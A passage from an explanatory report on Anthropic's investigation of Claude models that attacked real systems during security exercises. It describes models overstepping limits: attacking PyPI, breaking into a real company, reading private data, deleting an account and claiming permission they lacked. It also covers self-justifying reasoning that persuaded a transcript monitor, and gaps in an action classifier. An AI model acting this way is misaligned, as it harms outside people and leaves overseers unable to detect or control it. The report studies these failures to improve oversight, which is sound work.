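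The NLA also produced descriptions of the model rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". These appeared consistently in 103 of 2,430 answers (about 4%) in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic points out that the descriptions may simply summarise the text, because the model was arguing that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued its task afterwards.

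### Where the methods agree and where they clash

| Method | Main result for Mythos 5 | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | It recognised real evidence in about 1% of actions, and fresh instances did so for 79% of outputs | The fresh instances lacked the context |
| Questioning | It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, or 27% when told they were private | Answers changed with wording and timing |
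| Resampling | Doubts rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions didn't change | The edited transcripts were artificial |
| Internal readings | 19% of actions that called the environment simulated had a "this is real" signal | There was no comparison with a real simulation |

The first three methods all indicate that Mythos 5's confidence in the simulation came partly from its own earlier commitments. It read evidence differently in context, acknowledged less risk as the run went on, and needed a fresh reminder to stop. The internal readings fit this account but add little to it.

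The methods lead to different conclusions about whether the stated belief caused the attack. In the original transcript, the model's stated reason for going ahead is that it was in a simulation. In the reruns, it often went ahead even when it no longer sounded sure of this. An investigator with only the transcript would probably have recommended clearer signs that the internet was real, but at action 67 such signs made no measurable difference.

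Questioning the model and reading its reasoning can also give different results for the same reruns. When signs of a real internet were added, the reasoning at action 67 usually mentioned the possibility that the target was real. But when Anthropic asked about real-world impact at the end of the reruns, only 17% of answers acknowledged any, compared with 10% without the added signs. Those figures combine both starting points and have wide, overlapping margins of error, but they are far below the 88% that Anthropic got with a similar question shortly after the model committed to its plan in the original transcript.

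It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 was deceiving anyone. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The private-note result and the internal readings leave the possibility open, but both have ordinary explanations.

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, because trusting the model's own account had led to the claim Anthropic withdrew. Anthropic also says it is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the reruns. It used language models to classify most of the text, and a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient distorts a single percentage more than a difference between two. The reruns deserve the most weight as evidence of what caused the attack.

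### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different task, to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. This company was also attacked in three other runs of the same exercise.

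When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether the company was a real operating company, the model answered yes 89% of the time. But in 75% of its answers to another question, it claimed to have permission to access the system, usually on the assumption that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, the model always conceded that it had none.

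The reruns support this account of the model's reasons.

| Edit to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the user that access is prohibited | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. If that is the number, the notice lowered the rate by between 28 and 64 percentage points. The registration record might have lowered it by as much as 21 points without the experiment detecting it, so we can't conclude that the record had no effect. The contrast between the two edits is still clear, and most of the activity that remained after the notice was reading data.

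Opus 4.7's behaviour was consistent with its stated belief that it had permission, since it mostly stopped when the evidence showed otherwise. It was still reckless, because it questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. Training it to check who owns a system before entering it would fix this. If the storage agent deleted the backups because it assumed it was allowed to, a notice on the backup folder should usually stop it too.

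### The research model that stopped

The remaining incident in the July account involved an internal research model with abilities similar to Mythos 5's. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it on the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens considering whether that internet was real and decided it was a sealed replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system that it took for another competitor's target. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

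In July, Anthropic had cautiously treated this as a hopeful sign, because the newest of the three models was the only one to stop. The reruns weakened that conclusion. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it kept repeating the same reasoning, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

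The rate fell to zero when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, so recognising a real company did matter. The rate rose to 100% when Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. The model could recognise a reason to stop, but it rarely did so unaided.

Its reasoning was also biased, though less severely than Mythos 5's. It read 31% of the evidence from its long deliberation as real, while a separate instance shown the same evidence piece by piece read 66% as real. When questioned, it always admitted at least some bias. Asked whether it would proceed if its target were certainly real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

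Having no way to end the task may have contributed to the model's behaviour. When Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time, within four turns of finding that its target was down. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a faulty command prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times, but also broke into an outside system and read a person's private information. Anthropic hasn't yet studied this case in the same depth.

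### How the reasoning misled a monitor

Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the three main incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, so it would probably have missed the attack. The model's written reasoning had persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

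OpenAI's tests found that monitors generally do better when they can read the chain of thought. The Mythos 5 case is an exception because the reasoning was an argument for the wrong conclusion. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the research model's incident, the monitor flagged nothing without the reasoning, and raised an alarm with it only because the model had noticed and described the harm it was causing.

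A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate whenever either run raises an alarm. This would have caught both incidents, but it would also raise more false alarms. Anthropic says it is making its monitoring more robust to biased reasoning.

In the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding product, a classifier checks each action before it runs. This safeguard had the opposite weakness. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that model's actions looked like an ordinary security exercise.

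### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2–4% of reinforcement-learning episodes for its recent models. The most common form in Mythos 5's training was deciding that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. If training had consistently rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more common, but for Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training.

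Some computer-use tasks, set on mock websites, were closer to the incident. In some of these tasks, the intended solution was missing because of a mistake, and Mythos 5 responded by guessing passwords or resetting other people's accounts. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that this was only a sandbox. Episodes in which it justified bad behaviour this way made up about 0.025% of its training.

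The websites in those tasks really were fake. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulated environments may have taught its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. That is plausible, but the rates don't clearly explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse in later tests than its successor, Opus 5. Late in training, this kind of justification appeared in about 0.14% of Mythos 5's episodes in the relevant groups of tasks, and in 0.21% of Opus 5's.

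A decision about the training mix may explain the incident better. Anthropic had prepared some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Anthropic chose the version without them because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. It now calls that choice a mistake.

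To check, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with a broader set of such tasks. The copy had averaged about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower scores mean less biased reasoning. With the added tasks it scored 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. This is good evidence that such training can reduce biased reasoning. It doesn't show how much leaving out the original set of tasks contributed to the attack, because the new set was apparently larger.

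Biased reasoning may also be only part of the explanation. On the same scale, earlier models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 mostly averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, worse than Mythos 5. Yet Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs of an impossible security exercise, compared with 21–39% for the four older models tested. Greater persistence or ability may account for some of the difference.

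Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of those simulated runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, in every case only after the model's output had described the environment as fake. That description was correct, so the result is hard to apply to real systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

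A later Anthropic test, called Siren, used routine tasks in deliberately weakened environments. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used forbidden resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newest models in 0.6–1.6%. Stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to go beyond them. The improvement is large, but these scenarios were also artificial, so the rates don't measure behaviour in everyday use.

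### Independent checks

Anthropic built the models, ran the exercises and conducted the assessment, so an outside investigation matters. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic said the two were also discussing access to the models, which Wijk and colleagues lacked at OpenAI. This access would let METR repeat the reruns.

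The Decoder reports that METR has its own list of questions such an investigation should answer, including whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular reinforcement-learning tasks produced the behaviour. Anthropic's assessment addresses both questions but doesn't settle them.

Two METR publications on Anthropic from autumn 2026 don't contain the results of this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report from August, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The other, a November report, covers how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from METR's work on the hacking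 incidents.

The UK institute found motivated reasoning in its own incident, which gives the diagnosis some independent support. But that incident involved a different attack, so the finding can't confirm what happened in the PyPI run.

Some outside commentary puts more emphasis on the broken environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the places where companies deliberately remove a model's restrictions are less controlled than anyone had assumed. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The lack of it explains how the model reached PyPI, but not why it kept going when there were signs that PyPI was real.

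Anthropic has published the PyPI transcript so that other researchers can analyse it. They can check Anthropic's interpretation of the model's reasoning and show the same tool outputs to other models. They would need access to Mythos 5 to repeat the questioning or the reruns, and access to its weights to repeat the internal readings.
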